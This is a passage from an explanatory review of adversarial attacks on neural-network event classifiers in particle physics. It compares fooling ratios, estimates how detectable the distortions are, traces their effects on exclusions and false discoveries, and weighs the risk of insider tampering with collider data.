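| Top or W pairs | 0.600 → 0.580 | 0.020 ± 0.005 | 0.842 → 0.815 | 0.027 ± 0.001 |
| Quark or gluon jets | 0.794 → 0.781 | 0.013 ± 0.003 | 0.704 → 0.692 | 0.012 ± 0.003 |
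| Missing transverse energy | 0.490 → 0.480 | 0.011 ± 0.004 | 0.668 → 0.658 | 0.010 ± 0.004 |

Flek and colleagues repeated the first test with an objective modelled on the Carlini–Wagner attack, which also penalises the total size of the shifts. This attack lowered signal efficiency by 0.028 ± 0.005 and the AUC by 0.020 ± 0.001. The first attack lowered the AUC more, but the second may have lowered signal efficiency more, so neither is clearly the worst case within the limits. Requiring more confident misclassification can raise the fooling ratio, but it also distorts individual features more visibly.

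### Events close to the threshold

According to Flek and colleagues, the attack works by pushing events already near the decision threshold across it. They found most of the misclassified events near the threshold.

A rough calculation supports this for the first task. Suppose the scores of the two classes follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. An AUC of 0.842 then corresponds to means 1.42 standard deviations apart, and an AUC of 0.815 to means 1.27 apart. If the attack moves both classes equally, each shifts by 0.075 standard deviations towards the other. With a threshold midway between the means, about 2.3% of events are close enough to cross it, in line with the reported fooling ratio. The same calculation gives less than 1% for the other two tasks, so it does not fully explain their flips.

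Ordinary measurement errors also push some events across a threshold. Flek and colleagues do not report how many labels random shifts of the same size would change, so the 2–3% is hard to interpret. With 12 equally important features, a coordinated shift would typically move the score about 3.5 times as far as a random one. Random shifts would also correct some wrong labels, so their net effect on performance would be smaller still.

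The attack has another advantage over a real detector error because it uses each event's true class. If a signal event and a background event have identical features, the attack pushes them in opposite directions, which no detector could do. Nachman and Shimmin avoided this problem by training a network that altered every jet by the same rule, without seeing the jet's label.

### A check that can miss real differences

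To test whether the altered sample looks normal, Flek and colleagues trained a second network to separate original events from altered ones. For top-quark events its AUC was 0.495 ± 0.002, no better than guessing. They take this as evidence that the two samples are statistically indistinguishable.

The drop in the first network's performance suggests that the original and altered events can be told apart. If its scores for top-quark events shift by 0.075 widths, those scores alone should separate original from altered events with an AUC of about 0.52. The second network had the same design and could in principle have learned the same score, so it probably missed a real difference. If the top-quark scores did not shift, the background scores must have shifted twice as far.

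Analysts might notice such a shift, since they often compare predicted scores with data. In a pure background sample, about 700 events would be enough to detect a shift of 0.075 widths at two standard deviations, if the prediction had no other uncertainty. Unlike Nachman and Shimmin's attack, this attack has no term that keeps the scores of background events unchanged.

### The comparison with simple cuts

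Flek and colleagues also applied a simple selection to each task and concluded that the attack has a negligible effect on such selections. For top-quark pairs, they required more than two jets, with the most energetic above 60 GeV and the second above 40 GeV. The signal efficiency stayed at 39.4% and the background rejection at 87.6% under the attack.

This comparison favours the cuts because the attack used the network's gradients to find the changes that would most degrade its classification. These need not be the changes that would most affect a cut at 60 GeV. An attack on the cut itself would push the leading jet below 60 GeV in signal events just above the threshold. A shift of one standard deviation would remove signal events with leading jets between 60 and about 61.2 GeV. The cuts might still be more robust than the network, but this test does not establish that.

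The quark–gluon selection has a more basic problem. It accepts a jet as a quark jet if it has at most three tracks, a momentum dispersion below 2.5, and a girth that is either above 0.1 or above 0.5. For tracks with transverse momenta pᵢ, the momentum dispersion is

p_TD = √(Σpᵢ²) / Σpᵢ

This quantity equals 1 for a single track and 0.5 for four equal tracks. It cannot exceed 1, so requiring it to be below 2.5 rejects nothing. An upper limit below 1 would not help either, because it would tend to remove quark jets first. Gluon jets should have smaller values, as *QCD Masterclass Lectures on Jet Physics and Machine Learning* (2024) explains for the square of the quantity.

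Girth is the average distance of the tracks from the jet's axis, weighted by momentum. A girth "above 0.1 or above 0.5" means above 0.1, so this cut keeps the wider jets, but quark jets are typically narrower than gluon jets, according to *Quark-gluon Jet Discrimination At CMS* (2014). Only the limit on the number of tracks favors quark jets, and the attack cannot add or remove tracks.

As described, the selection is barely better than guessing, accepting 57.1% of quark jets and 50.9% of gluon jets. For a single yes-or-no selection, the AUC is the average of the signal efficiency and the background rejection, so the selection can be compared directly with the networks. The last two columns give the fraction of each method's advantage over guessing (its AUC minus 0.5) that the attack removed.

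| Task | AUC of cuts | AUC of network | Advantage lost by cuts | Advantage lost by network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top or W pairs | 0.635 | 0.842 | 0% | 8% |
| Quark or gluon jets | 0.531 | 0.704 | 24% | 6% |
| Missing transverse energy | 0.576 | 0.668 | 5% | 6% |

The 24% is very uncertain, since it comes from drops of 0.008 ± 0.005 in signal efficiency and 0.007 ± 0.004 in background rejection. Even so, the network is clearly more sensitive than the cuts only in the first task. For missing transverse energy, the "cut" was a threshold on the momentum sum of all tracks, so every track could affect it.

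### Does the penalty prevent one-sided shifts?

The ⟨z²⟩ term limits the size of the shifts, including any common shift. Flek and colleagues intend it to penalise shifts that all go the same way, but squaring removes the sign, so the term does not favour balanced shifts over one-sided ones. For example, the penalty is 0.25 whether all events shift up by 0.5 standard deviations or half shift up and half shift down by that amount. A penalty on ⟨z⟩², calculated separately for each feature, would favour balanced shifts.

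The χ² term could still discourage a common shift, since the shift changes the histogram, but how well it does so depends on the number of events. Suppose that a momentum distribution falls exponentially, by a factor of e every 40 GeV. Raising every momentum by 1%, or half a standard deviation, changes the number of events near 100 GeV by about 1.5%. The count in a bin with 1,000 events typically fluctuates by about 3%, so the shift would be hard to detect in the histogram.

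Flek and colleagues see roughly symmetric differences between original and altered samples in their plots of selected features. This is some evidence against large one-sided shifts, but it is weak for the missing-energy task. If the attack shrank the momentum of every track, positive values of p_x would fall and negative values would rise, so the shifts would look symmetric even though every track had lost momentum.

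A realistic test also probably should not forbid one-sided shifts, because calibration errors often have a direction, unlike the random scatter around zero caused by limited resolution. For example, an error in the calorimeter's energy scale moves all its energy measurements up or down together. In *Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector*, this was the largest calorimeter uncertainty for both networks shown in detail.

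### Which networks are most exposed?

The smallest network had the largest drop in AUC. Flek and colleagues suggest that it relies on a few important features, which makes it sensitive to shifts in them, whereas the larger networks base their decisions on many tracks, so each small change has less effect. Nachman and Shimmin found the opposite pattern in 2019, when their trained attack harmed the particle network more than the four-feature network.

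The 2026 ranking is less certain than it appears from the AUC values. The drops in signal efficiency differ by little more than their uncertainties. As a share of the advantage over random guessing, the AUC losses are 8%, 6% and 6%, with uncertainties of about 1.5 and 2.4 percentage points on the last two. Each network also had a different task, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of network design.

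The dilution argument works better for random shifts, which tend to cancel, than for shifts chosen by an attacker. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, before training, the vulnerability of common networks grows as the square root of the number of inputs.

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested how the number of inputs affects trained networks. They shrank high-resolution photographs to several sizes, which changed the number of inputs but kept the content much the same. Attacks needed less distortion at higher resolution, even against networks designed for robustness. The study leaves open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

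Several differences between the 2019 and 2026 attacks could explain their opposite rankings:

- **The altered inputs.** Nachman and Shimmin altered particles for both networks and recalculated the four jet features from them. Flek and colleagues altered the small network's features directly, but altered individual tracks for the other two.
- **The protected quantities.** The 2019 attack had to leave the mass of each background jet nearly unchanged, which shielded the four-feature network because it relied heavily on mass. The 2026 attack protected histograms, not the value of an important feature in each event.
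- **The allowed angles.** In 2019, the trained attack could move each particle's direction coordinates by up to 0.02. In 2026, a track 0.2 from the jet's axis could move by at most 0.0006 in that coordinate. This removed much of the attack's power over the angular pattern inside a jet.
- **The strength of the attack.** The first two networks in 2026 faced 20 steps of size 0.04, while the transformer faced only 15 steps of size 0.02. Its p_y values were also nearly fixed.

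The amount of training may matter too. Nachman and Shimmin found that undertrained particle networks were less vulnerable. The 2026 graph network was trained on only 40,000 jets, compared with about 1.5 million for the quark–gluon networks of Gambhir and colleagues and 9 million for the ATLAS top-jet networks. The graph network may not have learned the fine patterns that make a particle network fragile. Adding altered jets to its training data improved its AUC on ordinary jets, which also suggests it was short of data.

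The ATLAS results support one part of Flek and colleagues' explanation, that the number of parameters does not determine vulnerability. ParticleNet had much larger uncertainties than an Energy Flow Network, even though it had fewer parameters (about 765,000 compared with about 959,000). The information a network uses therefore seems to matter more than its size. The Energy Flow Network gives little weight to low-momentum particles, which makes it less sensitive to them but also less accurate.

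The largest uncertainties in the ATLAS study came from the theory of how jets form, not from the detector. In a test without detector simulation, Gambhir and colleagues also found that more complex networks depended more on the choice of jet simulation. The 2026 attack cannot reproduce most differences between jet simulations because it only adjusts existing tracks within assumed measurement errors. A particle network could therefore withstand the attack and still depend strongly on how jet formation is modelled.

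The 2019 study is better evidence for ranking networks by robustness, because both of its networks classified the same jets and both attacks acted on the same particles. The ranking still depended on what the attack had to preserve. Repeated FGSM, which did not preserve the jet's mass, reduced the relative discovery significance of both networks by about the same percentage.

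## How fooling rates are measured and why they range from 2% to 90%

Flek and colleagues limited their attack to changes within measurement errors, and it flipped the labels of 2–3% of events. CONSERVAttack flipped 89% on the Higgs data, and the winning attack in the Bonn competition flipped 100%. These figures cannot be used to rank the networks or the attacks, because the researchers counted different events and allowed different changes.

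### Which events count

Bechtle and colleagues divide the number of events whose predicted class changes by the total number of events. Flek and colleagues do the same for their measurement-error attack, but in the RDSA study they count only events that the network originally classified correctly, as did the organisers of the Bonn competition.

An invented example with 1,000 events shows the difference. The attack pushes each event away from the class that the network first gave it.

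| First classification | Events | Label flips | Label stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 800 | 160 | 640 |
| Wrong | 200 | 140 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |

The fooling ratio, the share of labels an attack flips, depends on which events are counted. If a network labels 800 of 1,000 events correctly, and an attack flips 160 of the right labels and 140 of the wrong ones, the ratio is 30% for all events and 20% for the correctly labeled ones. The network's accuracy falls only from 80% to 78%, because the 140 wrong labels become right. The MiniFool attack of Flek and colleagues can have this effect because it flips wrong labels more easily than right ones.

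FGSM and PGD usually push events away from their true class instead, so events that were already misclassified tend to stay that way. If the same 160 correct labels flipped and no wrong ones did, the ratio would be 16% over all events and still 20% over the correct ones, but accuracy would fall to 64%. With such an attack, the ratio over all events can hardly exceed the network's original accuracy. CONSERVAttack also follows the gradient of the loss, so its ratio of 0.89 implies that either the network was at least 89% accurate or many wrong labels became right.

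In the competition, the network had classified all 5,000 events correctly before the attack, so both definitions give the same result.

A network that labels every event as background has a fooling ratio of zero, so a low ratio does not show that a network classifies well. The competition's other task avoided this problem by averaging the accuracy on ordinary and altered events. Stefanopoulos and Voskou won it with accuracies of 0.88 on ordinary events and about 0.72 on altered ones. If both test sets contained the same events, at least about 16% of the network's labels must have flipped, and more if some of the flips corrected mistakes.

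### Threshold and class balance

A label flips only if the classifier score crosses the threshold, so the fooling ratio depends on where the threshold is set. The top-squark search used a threshold of 0.93 for the smallest mass gaps. If an attack lowered an event's score from 0.97 to 0.60, the search would no longer select the event, but a fooling ratio calculated at a threshold of 0.5 would not include it. The same ratio would include an event whose score fell from 0.52 to 0.48, even though the search would not have selected it at either score.

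The fooling ratio also depends on the mix of signal and background. If an attack flips 40% of signal events and 5% of background events, the ratio is 22.5% in a sample with equal numbers of each. In a sample with 1% signal, which is closer to real collision data, it is 5.4%. Reporting a separate ratio for each class avoids this ambiguity.

### Allowed change, knowledge and effort

Attacks that are allowed to change events more usually flip more labels, but some attacks can't reach their stated limit. In his talk on RDSA, Saala described PGD attacks with limits between 0.5 and 4.0. Each attack took 40 steps of 0.0035 times the limit, so even if every step went the same way, a feature could move by only 14% of the limit.

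The attacker's knowledge of the network also affects the fooling ratio. Bechtle and colleagues tested their Higgs networks with altered events made for other networks of the same design. The average fooling ratio was about 0.70, which is slightly raised by the inclusion of events made for the network under test. The attack settings also differed from those that gave 0.89, so lack of access to the weights may not explain the whole gap. For studying mismodelling, 0.70 is the more relevant figure, because a flaw in a simulation is not tailored to one network.

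Fooling rates also depend on how extensively an attack searches. In the competition, Stefanopoulos and Voskou ran repeated searches totaling more than eight million steps per event. The fooling ratio reached 100% within a few rounds and could no longer measure improvement, but the average change kept shrinking, from 0.002 to about 0.0012, which showed that the attack was still improving.

The measurement-error attack took 15 or 20 steps. A low fooling ratio after a short search may mean that the network is robust or that the attack stopped too soon.

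### Retraining with new random seeds

A single network may be unusually easy or hard to fool because of its random starting weights, so Bechtle and colleagues trained ten networks for each task. For the measurement-error attack, Flek and colleagues repeated every training run with new starting weights and new splits of the data, and reported the spread. In the RDSA study, they estimated the uncertainty by running the attack ten times on each model. This estimate reflects the randomness of the attack but not how much the result would change with another network.

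Retraining also gives a baseline, because two networks trained from different starting weights disagree about some events even without an attack. If they disagreed about 4% of events, a fooling ratio of 3% would be smaller than the effect of retraining.

### Why random noise is the needed comparison

Researchers need to compare an attack with random changes of the same size, as Nachman and Shimmin did in their plots, to show that a network is especially vulnerable to deliberately chosen changes.

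A rough estimate can compare the measurement-error attack on top-quark and W-boson pairs with random changes of the same size. Suppose again that the attack moves normally distributed scores by 0.075 standard deviations and so flips about 2.3% of labels. Random changes would typically move a score by only about 0.02 standard deviations and flip about 0.5% of labels.

A fair comparison also gives random changes as many attempts as the attack. In the same estimate, if each event gets 100 random changes and counts as fooled when any one of them flips its label, the fooling ratio rises to about 3.4%, which is higher than the ratio for the chosen changes. RDSA's fooling ratio would also be easier to interpret alongside the ratio for a single draw.

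### The published rates side by side

| Test | Fooling ratio | Events counted | Limits on the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stefanopoulos and Voskou, jets | 1.00 | First classified correctly | None fixed, but larger changes lower the score |
| Bechtle and colleagues, Higgs | 0.89 | All | Similar histograms and linear correlations |
| Same study, control region constrained | Nearly 0.8 | All | Same limits, but only in the control region |
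| Same study, events mostly made for other networks | About 0.70 | All | Similar histograms and linear correlations |
| Same study, jets | 0.675 | All | Similar histograms and linear correlations |
| Flek and colleagues, IceCube | 1 of 7 | Selected candidates | Changes weighed against 10% errors on each pixel |
| Flek and colleagues, three tasks | 0.02–0.03 | All | Three measurement errors per feature, similar histograms |

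The table leaves out RDSA, whose fooling ratios appear only in plots, and the attacks of Nachman and Shimmin, who measured a 25% loss of significance instead of counting flipped classifications. Converting that loss into a fooling ratio would require the scores of the individual events.

The fooling ratios of 0.89 and 0.02–0.03 measure different things, so one network could have both. Bechtle and colleagues asked whether a network can misclassify most of a sample whose histograms and correlations look about right, even if single events change a lot. Flek and colleagues kept every feature within a few measurement errors of its original value and asked how many labels can still change.

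Neither limit is clearly right for mismodelling. Errors in the theory of jet formation can exceed the detector's measurement errors, but they are unlikely to rearrange events as freely as CONSERVAttack does.

### Flips that leave the count unchanged

A search depends on how many events pass the selection, so an event pushed out cancels one pushed in. Suppose 200 of 1,000 background events pass. If an attack pushes 20 of them out and 20 others in, the fooling ratio is 4%, but 200 events still pass. If it pushes 40 in and none out, the ratio is also 4%, but 240 events pass.

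For one class at a fixed threshold, the number of flips is the number of events that enter the selection plus the number that leave it, while the number of selected events changes only by the difference between the two. The efficiency for that class therefore cannot change by more than its fooling ratio, but it may change by much less.

The total number of selected events can stay constant even when signal is lost. For example, if 20 signal events leave the selection and 20 background events enter it, the search becomes less sensitive.

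### Every change in efficiency leaves a trace

The total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are. For an original distribution P and an altered distribution Q, it is

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

where A can be any set of possible events, and pₖ and qₖ are the fractions of events in each small cell k of the feature space. The events that score above a threshold form one such set. For a single class, the efficiency before the attack is P(A) and the efficiency afterwards is Q(A), so

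|ε − ε′| ≤ TV(P, Q)

The same argument applies to the distribution of the classifier score alone. An attack that changes the efficiency for a class must also change that class's score distribution. For example, if the signal efficiency falls by 0.02, the score distributions of original and altered signal events must differ by at least 0.02 in total variation.

The bound also implies that an ideal classifier separating original from altered events has an AUC of at least 0.5 + TV/2, whatever the shape of the score distributions. In the top-quark test, where Flek and colleagues' second network did no better than guessing, the signal efficiency fell by 0.020. An ideal classifier should therefore reach an AUC of at least 0.51, provided the threshold didn't move to keep the background rejection fixed.

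A real change in signal efficiency may be too small to detect. Distinguishing an efficiency of 0.60 from one of 0.58 at three standard deviations takes about 11,000 signal events in each sample, and real samples of that size don't exist for an undiscovered particle.

The trace may also lie in the blinded region, as it did for the signal jets in Nachman and Shimmin's attack.

CONSERVAttack should leave a much larger trace. Suppose a network selects 85% of signal events and 15% of background events, and the attack flips 89% of the predicted labels in every group. The share of signal selected falls to 23%, and the share of background selected rises to 77%. In a control region with almost pure background, analysts comparing scores would notice the change immediately. They would be less likely to notice it in an equal mixture of signal and background, because half of all events would pass the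 threshold before and after the attack. The bound applies to each class separately, but real events have no class labels.

### How much data would expose a "small" distortion?

Bechtle and colleagues set no significance threshold for D_JS or Δ_F, but a χ² test can roughly estimate how much data would be needed to detect the distortions. The estimates below are not from their paper.

For small differences between two histograms,

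D_JS² ≈ Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ)² / (8mₖ)

where mₖ is the average of pₖ and qₖ. If analysts compare two independent samples of N events each, the distortion raises the expected χ² by about 4N·D_JS². With 200 bins, the number that Bechtle and colleagues used for the Higgs data, χ² has 199 degrees of freedom and fluctuates by √(2 × 199), or about 20. An increase of three standard deviations is therefore about 60. For a D_JS of 0.02, this requires

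N ≈ 60 / (4 × 0.02²) ≈ 37,000

or roughly 40,000 events per sample. The same calculation for the other reported distances, again with 200 bins, gives:

| Test | D_JS | Typical difference per bin | Events needed per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs, full sample | 0.02 | 6% | 37,000 |
| Jets | 0.045 | 13% | 7,400 |
| Higgs, control region | 0.05 | 14% | 6,000 |

By this estimate, the distortion would be undetectable in a control region with 219 events, like the one in the top-squark search. In two samples of 150,000 events each, roughly the size of the Higgs training set, a D_JS of 0.02 would be detectable at about 12 standard deviations. Bechtle and colleagues say the distortions are well within the expected statistical uncertainties, which can be true only for small enough samples.

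The estimate assumes that chance is the only source of differences between the samples and that every bin holds enough events for the χ² test. Several things would change the result:

- **Known uncertainties.** If analysts already allow for differences of about 6% in each bin, more data would not expose a distortion of that size.
- **Size of the simulation.** If the simulated sample is much larger than the real one, about 19,000 real events are enough for a D_JS of 0.02.
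- **Bin width.** With 20 bins and the same D_JS, about 12,000 events per sample would do. But wider bins can also hide the distortion, if the attack mostly moves events between neighbouring narrow bins.
- **Number of features.** The reported D_JS is an average over features, so some features change more than others. Analysts who check 30 features also have about a 4% chance of finding a fluctuation of three standard deviations in at least one of them, if the features are independent.

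The two samples must also be independent. If researchers compare altered events with their own originals, unchanged values appear in both histograms, which then agree more closely than histograms of independent samples would. Saala avoided this in his χ² tests of RDSA and PGD by splitting the dataset in half.

Correlations could expose the attack sooner. Bechtle and colleagues define Δ_F as the Frobenius norm of the change in the correlation table, divided by the norm of the original table. With 30 features, the 1s on the diagonal make the original norm at least √30, or about 5.5, so a Δ_F of 0.2 means the change has a norm of at least 1.1. Spread evenly, that is about 0.04 per correlation, compared with 0.007 if Δ_F were not divided by the original norm. Two independent samples of about 13,000 events each would be enough to detect such a change in a single weak correlation at three standard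 deviations, and a combined test of all 435 pairs should need fewer.

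## What altered inputs would do to a published search

Analysts in a search compare the number of selected events with a prediction. If the classifier scores real events differently from simulated ones, the prediction may be wrong, and the effect depends on which events cross the selection threshold.

| Difference between real events and simulation | Effect on the search |
|---|---|
| Less signal passes than predicted | Analysts may miss a real particle or exclude too much |
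| More signal passes than predicted | Analysts exclude less than they could |
| More background passes than predicted | Analysts see a false excess |
| Less background passes than predicted | Analysts may miss a real particle, because its events only fill the gap, or exclude too much |

### Exclusions that are too strong

Nachman and Shimmin used attacks that pushed signal out of the selection. They warned that such an error could lead physicists to rule out a correct theory or miss a discovery.

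Suppose that the event count in a search allows at most 12 selected signal events. If analysts believe that 60% of signal events pass the selection, they exclude any theory that predicts more than 20 signal events before selection. If only 45% of real signal events pass, 12 selected events could come from nearly 27 produced ones. The publication would then exclude a theory that predicts 24 signal events, even though that theory is compatible with the data.

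The effect on a mass limit can be fairly small, because heavier particles are produced less often. The ATLAS top-squark search excluded masses below about 1,060 GeV. If the production rate halves with every extra 100 GeV of mass, and the analysts had overestimated the signal efficiency by about 30%, the correct limit would be about 40 GeV lower, at roughly 1,020 GeV. Later searches usually cover the same masses with more data, but they could repeat the error if they relied on the same simulation.

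### How 50 background events could imitate a discovery

Suppose a search has 100,000 background events and the simulation predicts that 100 will pass. If 150 pass in the real data, the extra 50 are only 0.05% of the background, but the simple formula, 50/√100, gives an excess of 5 standard deviations. A fuller calculation for counts of this size gives 4.7.

This assumes that the analysts know the expected background exactly. Nachman (2019), in *A guide for deploying Deep Learning in LHC searches*, includes the uncertainty on the background in the formula. With B predicted background events and a relative uncertainty u, the significance is

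excess / √(B + (uB)²)

A 10% uncertainty on 100 events is 10 events, so the significance falls to 50/√(100 + 10²), or about 3.5. The fuller calculation gives 3.2. In the top-squark search, the uncertainty was as high as 23% in some signal regions, which would reduce the false excess to 2 standard deviations.

Collecting more data would not remove the error, because the false excess would grow with the background:

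| Predicted background | Observed events | Significance with no background uncertainty | Significance with 10% uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 15.8 | 4.8 |
| 10,000 | 15,000 | 50 | 5.0 |

With a 10% uncertainty, the significance approaches 5 but never exceeds it, because the false excess is five times the uncertainty. The assigned uncertainty therefore protects the analysts only if it is a reasonable fraction of the error they overlooked.

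Small event counts also offer some protection against a false discovery. In the top-squark test, with 13.2 ± 1.3 expected background events, a significance of 5 would have required about 38 observed events, so mismodelling would have had to nearly triple the selected background. A false discovery is more plausible in a search with hundreds or thousands of selected events.

The 0.05% in this example is not directly comparable with the 2–3% of labels that Flek and colleagues flipped within measurement errors. Their thresholds were much looser, so far more events were close enough to cross them, and their figure counts flips in both directions.

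The size of the score shift is a better comparison. If background scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold that 0.1% of events pass is 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. Raising that share to 0.15% takes a shift of about 0.12 standard deviations. The attack on top-quark and W-boson pairs moved the scores by roughly 0.075 standard deviations, by the earlier estimate. That shift would add about 28 events here, giving an excess of 2.8 standard deviations without a background uncertainty and 2.0 with a 10% one. The excess would be noticeable but not a discovery, and it would require every event's score to move upward. In a real search, the highest scores may not follow a normal distribution.

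### Estimating the background from data

Analysts can avoid much of this problem by using real events to predict the background. In the ABCD method, which Nachman describes, they choose two features that are independent in background events. A threshold on each feature divides the data into four regions. One region should contain most of the signal, and analysts use the other three to predict the background in that region.

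For example, one feature could be the classifier score and the other a jet's mass, if the new particle would appear only in a certain mass range. Suppose 100,000 background events fall inside this range and 200,000 outside it, and mismodelling raises the share with high scores from 0.1% to 0.15% everywhere. The table shows the number of events the simulation predicts and the number in the real data.

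| | Inside the mass range | Outside the mass range |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 100 → 150 | 200 → 300 |
| Low score | 99,900 → 99,850 | 199,800 → 199,700 |

The three regions without signal give a prediction of 300 × 99,850/199,700, or 150 events. This matches the observed number, so the false excess disappears even though the simulation is still wrong.

The method fails if the distortion occurs only inside the mass range. The high-score region outside that range would still hold 200 events, so the prediction would be about 100 and the 50 extra events would look like signal. After allowing for the statistical error on the prediction, the significance would be about 4.1. Bechtle and colleagues test this kind of situation, where the signal region differs from the regions analysts can check, in the version of CONSERVAttack that preserves only the control region.

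Nachman also warns that any dependence between the two features can increase the uncertainty on the background. If the dependence is strong enough, the method may not work at all. Such dependence can easily arise with a neural network, because a network that uses many features may learn the jet's mass even if mass is not one of its inputs.

In the top-squark search, rescaling the simulated top-quark pairs to data corrects an error in the total number of events, but not in the share with high scores. If eight events moved from a control region of 219 events to a signal region with 13.2 expected, the signal region would gain about 60%. The control region would lose less than 4%, which is smaller than the change of about 7% that chance alone typically causes in its count.

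### Less than optimal or biased

A flaw in a classifier can make a search less sensitive than it could be without making the published result wrong. Nachman calls such a search suboptimal, and calls a search biased if its stated probabilities are wrong.

A network that is too simple, or that was trained on too few events or for too little time, separates signal from background less well than an ideal classifier would. If the simulation still correctly predicts how many events pass, the analysts know how sensitive their search is and can draw correct conclusions from the count. If the simulation predicts the wrong number, even an excellent network can give a biased result.

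Nachman treats the trained network as a fixed function of an event's features. A jet's mass is also a complicated function of many measurements, but physicists do not assign an uncertainty to its definition. They ask how well they know the measurements and how well the simulation predicts the distribution of the result, and the same questions apply to a network's score.

If simulated events differ from real ones, training on them makes the network suboptimal, and using them to predict the count biases the result. Many analysts use the same simulation for both purposes, so one flaw can cause both problems.

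An exception occurs when analysts treat the network's output as an exact likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an event is with and without a signal. If they then use standard approximations to calculate the significance, an imperfect network can itself cause a bias. Nachman recommends avoiding this by simulating the whole experiment many times instead.

A fall in AUC from 0.842 to 0.815 could bias a search if analysts predicted the event count using the original performance but the classifier performed worse on the real data. It would not bias the search if they knew about the fall and used the lower performance in their prediction. Flek and colleagues measured the loss of performance but left the effects on event counts and fitted results to future work.

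A powerful network can also be worth using despite a known uncertainty in its response. Nachman considers adding a classifier with an uncertain background efficiency to a search that already uses another classifier. If each classifier keeps about 10% of the background and the relative uncertainty is also about 10%, the uncertain classifier would do more harm than good only once the search had on the order of 10,000 background events. The biggest challenge in using such networks, according to Nachman, is estimating that uncertainty for many related features at once.

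### What other checks would reveal

Calibrating a network with real events can replace a biased result with a known loss of sensitivity. Suppose a network selects 60% of simulated Z-boson jets but only 45% of real ones. Analysts can correct for the difference by multiplying the predicted efficiency by 0.75. The network still selects only 45% of the real jets, but the search no longer sets limits that are too strict.

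This correction is less reliable for a new particle, since its jets may differ from those of a Z boson. Calibrations also usually apply to individual objects, such as an electron or a jet. The top-squark network combines two leptons, two jets and the missing transverse momentum, and no known particle produces events just like those of top squarks. Analysts can therefore calibrate each input and still have the wrong distribution for the network's score.

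Checks of the score in validation regions are more useful for background. Any change in the background efficiency shifts the distribution of background scores by at least as much, so the checks can reveal the change if it is visible in the regions analysts are allowed to examine.

In the 50-event example, a smooth shift of the scores would be easy to see. Suppose a validation region contains the 1,000 background events with scores just below the threshold. The shift of 0.12 standard deviations that adds 50 events to the signal region would raise that count to about 1,360. Even with a 10% uncertainty on the prediction, this is an excess of 3.4 standard deviations. But the check would miss a distortion that affects only the highest scores.

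A smaller discrepancy, such as the one in a validation region of the top-squark search, is harder to interpret because, with many regions to check, some excesses of that size are likely to occur by chance.

Blinding does not reveal mismodelling, and the 2019 attack on jets passed the checks that analysts make before unblinding. After unblinding, analysts can examine the selected events to see whether an excess has the features expected of a new particle. This helps less when they see no excess, because the missing signal events are hidden among those that failed the selection.

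A second analysis of the same data would reveal a coding mistake or an unusual training run. It would be less likely to reveal a flaw in the simulation if the new network used similar inputs. Altered Higgs events that Bechtle and colleagues made mostly to fool other networks still fooled a network about 70% of the time. An analysis that used different features or estimated the background from data would be a stronger check than retraining the same network.

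A second experiment provides a more independent test. ATLAS and CMS have different detectors, calibration methods and analysis teams, so they are unlikely to share an error in detector modelling. But both use programs such as Pythia to simulate collisions, so a flaw in a shared program could affect both experiments. If each had the false excess of 50 events, with no background uncertainty, combining them would raise the significance from 5 to about 7 standard deviations. Agreement between the experiments is more convincing if they estimate the background from data or use different simulation programs.

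### Has this happened to a published search?

None of the studies of attacks on event classifiers identifies a published search in which this kind of error caused a false discovery or exclusion. The closest case is IceCube's seven tau-neutrino candidates, where physicists attacked the selected events themselves. They found one fragile candidate, but it did not undermine the detection.

To look for similar alterations in real data, Bechtle and colleagues trained networks to distinguish ordinary simulated events from events altered by CONSERVAttack, then applied them to collisions that CMS recorded in 2012. On average, the networks accepted nearly the same share of real events as ordinary as they did of ordinary simulated events, which suggests that real events do not generally resemble the altered ones. However, this share varied more between networks for real events than for simulated ones,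 and the test covered only one task and one kind of alteration.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that no search has been affected, because an exclusion that rules out slightly more than the data justify could remain in the literature for years without anyone noticing. A false discovery is more likely to be caught, since it would attract intense scrutiny and would probably fail to reappear in other data.

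### Deliberate tampering

Someone who wanted to create a false result would need to make the real data disagree with the prediction. An insider could try to do this in several places.

| What the insider alters | Likely effect | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Real data | Moves background into the selection or signal out of it | Anyone who recalculates the features from the raw detector data |
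| Simulated events | Makes the predicted background or signal efficiency wrong | Other teams that use the same events, or anyone who generates them again |
| Network weights | Usually makes the search less sensitive | Colleagues who retrain the network or compare it with a saved copy |
| Analysis code | Treats real and simulated events differently | Colleagues who review the code or write their own version |

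Changing the weights is of limited use to an insider because the same network scores both real and simulated events, so a worse network changes the prediction along with the data. In Nachman's terms, the search becomes suboptimal but not biased. To create a false excess, the insider would have to use different weights for the two samples or make the network respond to something found only in real data.

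An insider who altered the data might need to change very few events. In the 50-event example, the insider could use the network's gradients to find 50 background events that a small change would move past the threshold. The histograms of 100,000 events would barely change. But recalculating derived features, such as a jet's mass, would expose the alteration if the insider had not kept them consistent. Altering the raw detector data would avoid this inconsistency, but the changes would have to survive later processing.

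An outsider would need access to the data and either the network's weights or a similar network. An insider may already have all of this, but might find it easier to change the code or add fake events.

Bechtle and colleagues say that security is of "very little to no importance" in high-energy physics, in contrast to fields such as self-driving cars, but they give little argument for this. A likely reason is that outsiders do not normally supply the inputs to a collider's classifier, whereas anyone can put a misleading sticker on a road sign. Their view is reasonable for attacks from outside, but it does not rule out an attack by an insider. A more robust network would do little to stop an insider who can edit the prediction, so access controls and independent copies of the data are more relevant defences.

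### LIGO's search for a planted signal

Scientists at LIGO, which has gravitational-wave detectors in Hanford, Washington, and Livingston, Louisiana, had to consider tampering much more seriously. On September 14, 2015, both detectors recorded GW150914, a signal from two merging black holes and the first gravitational wave directly observed.

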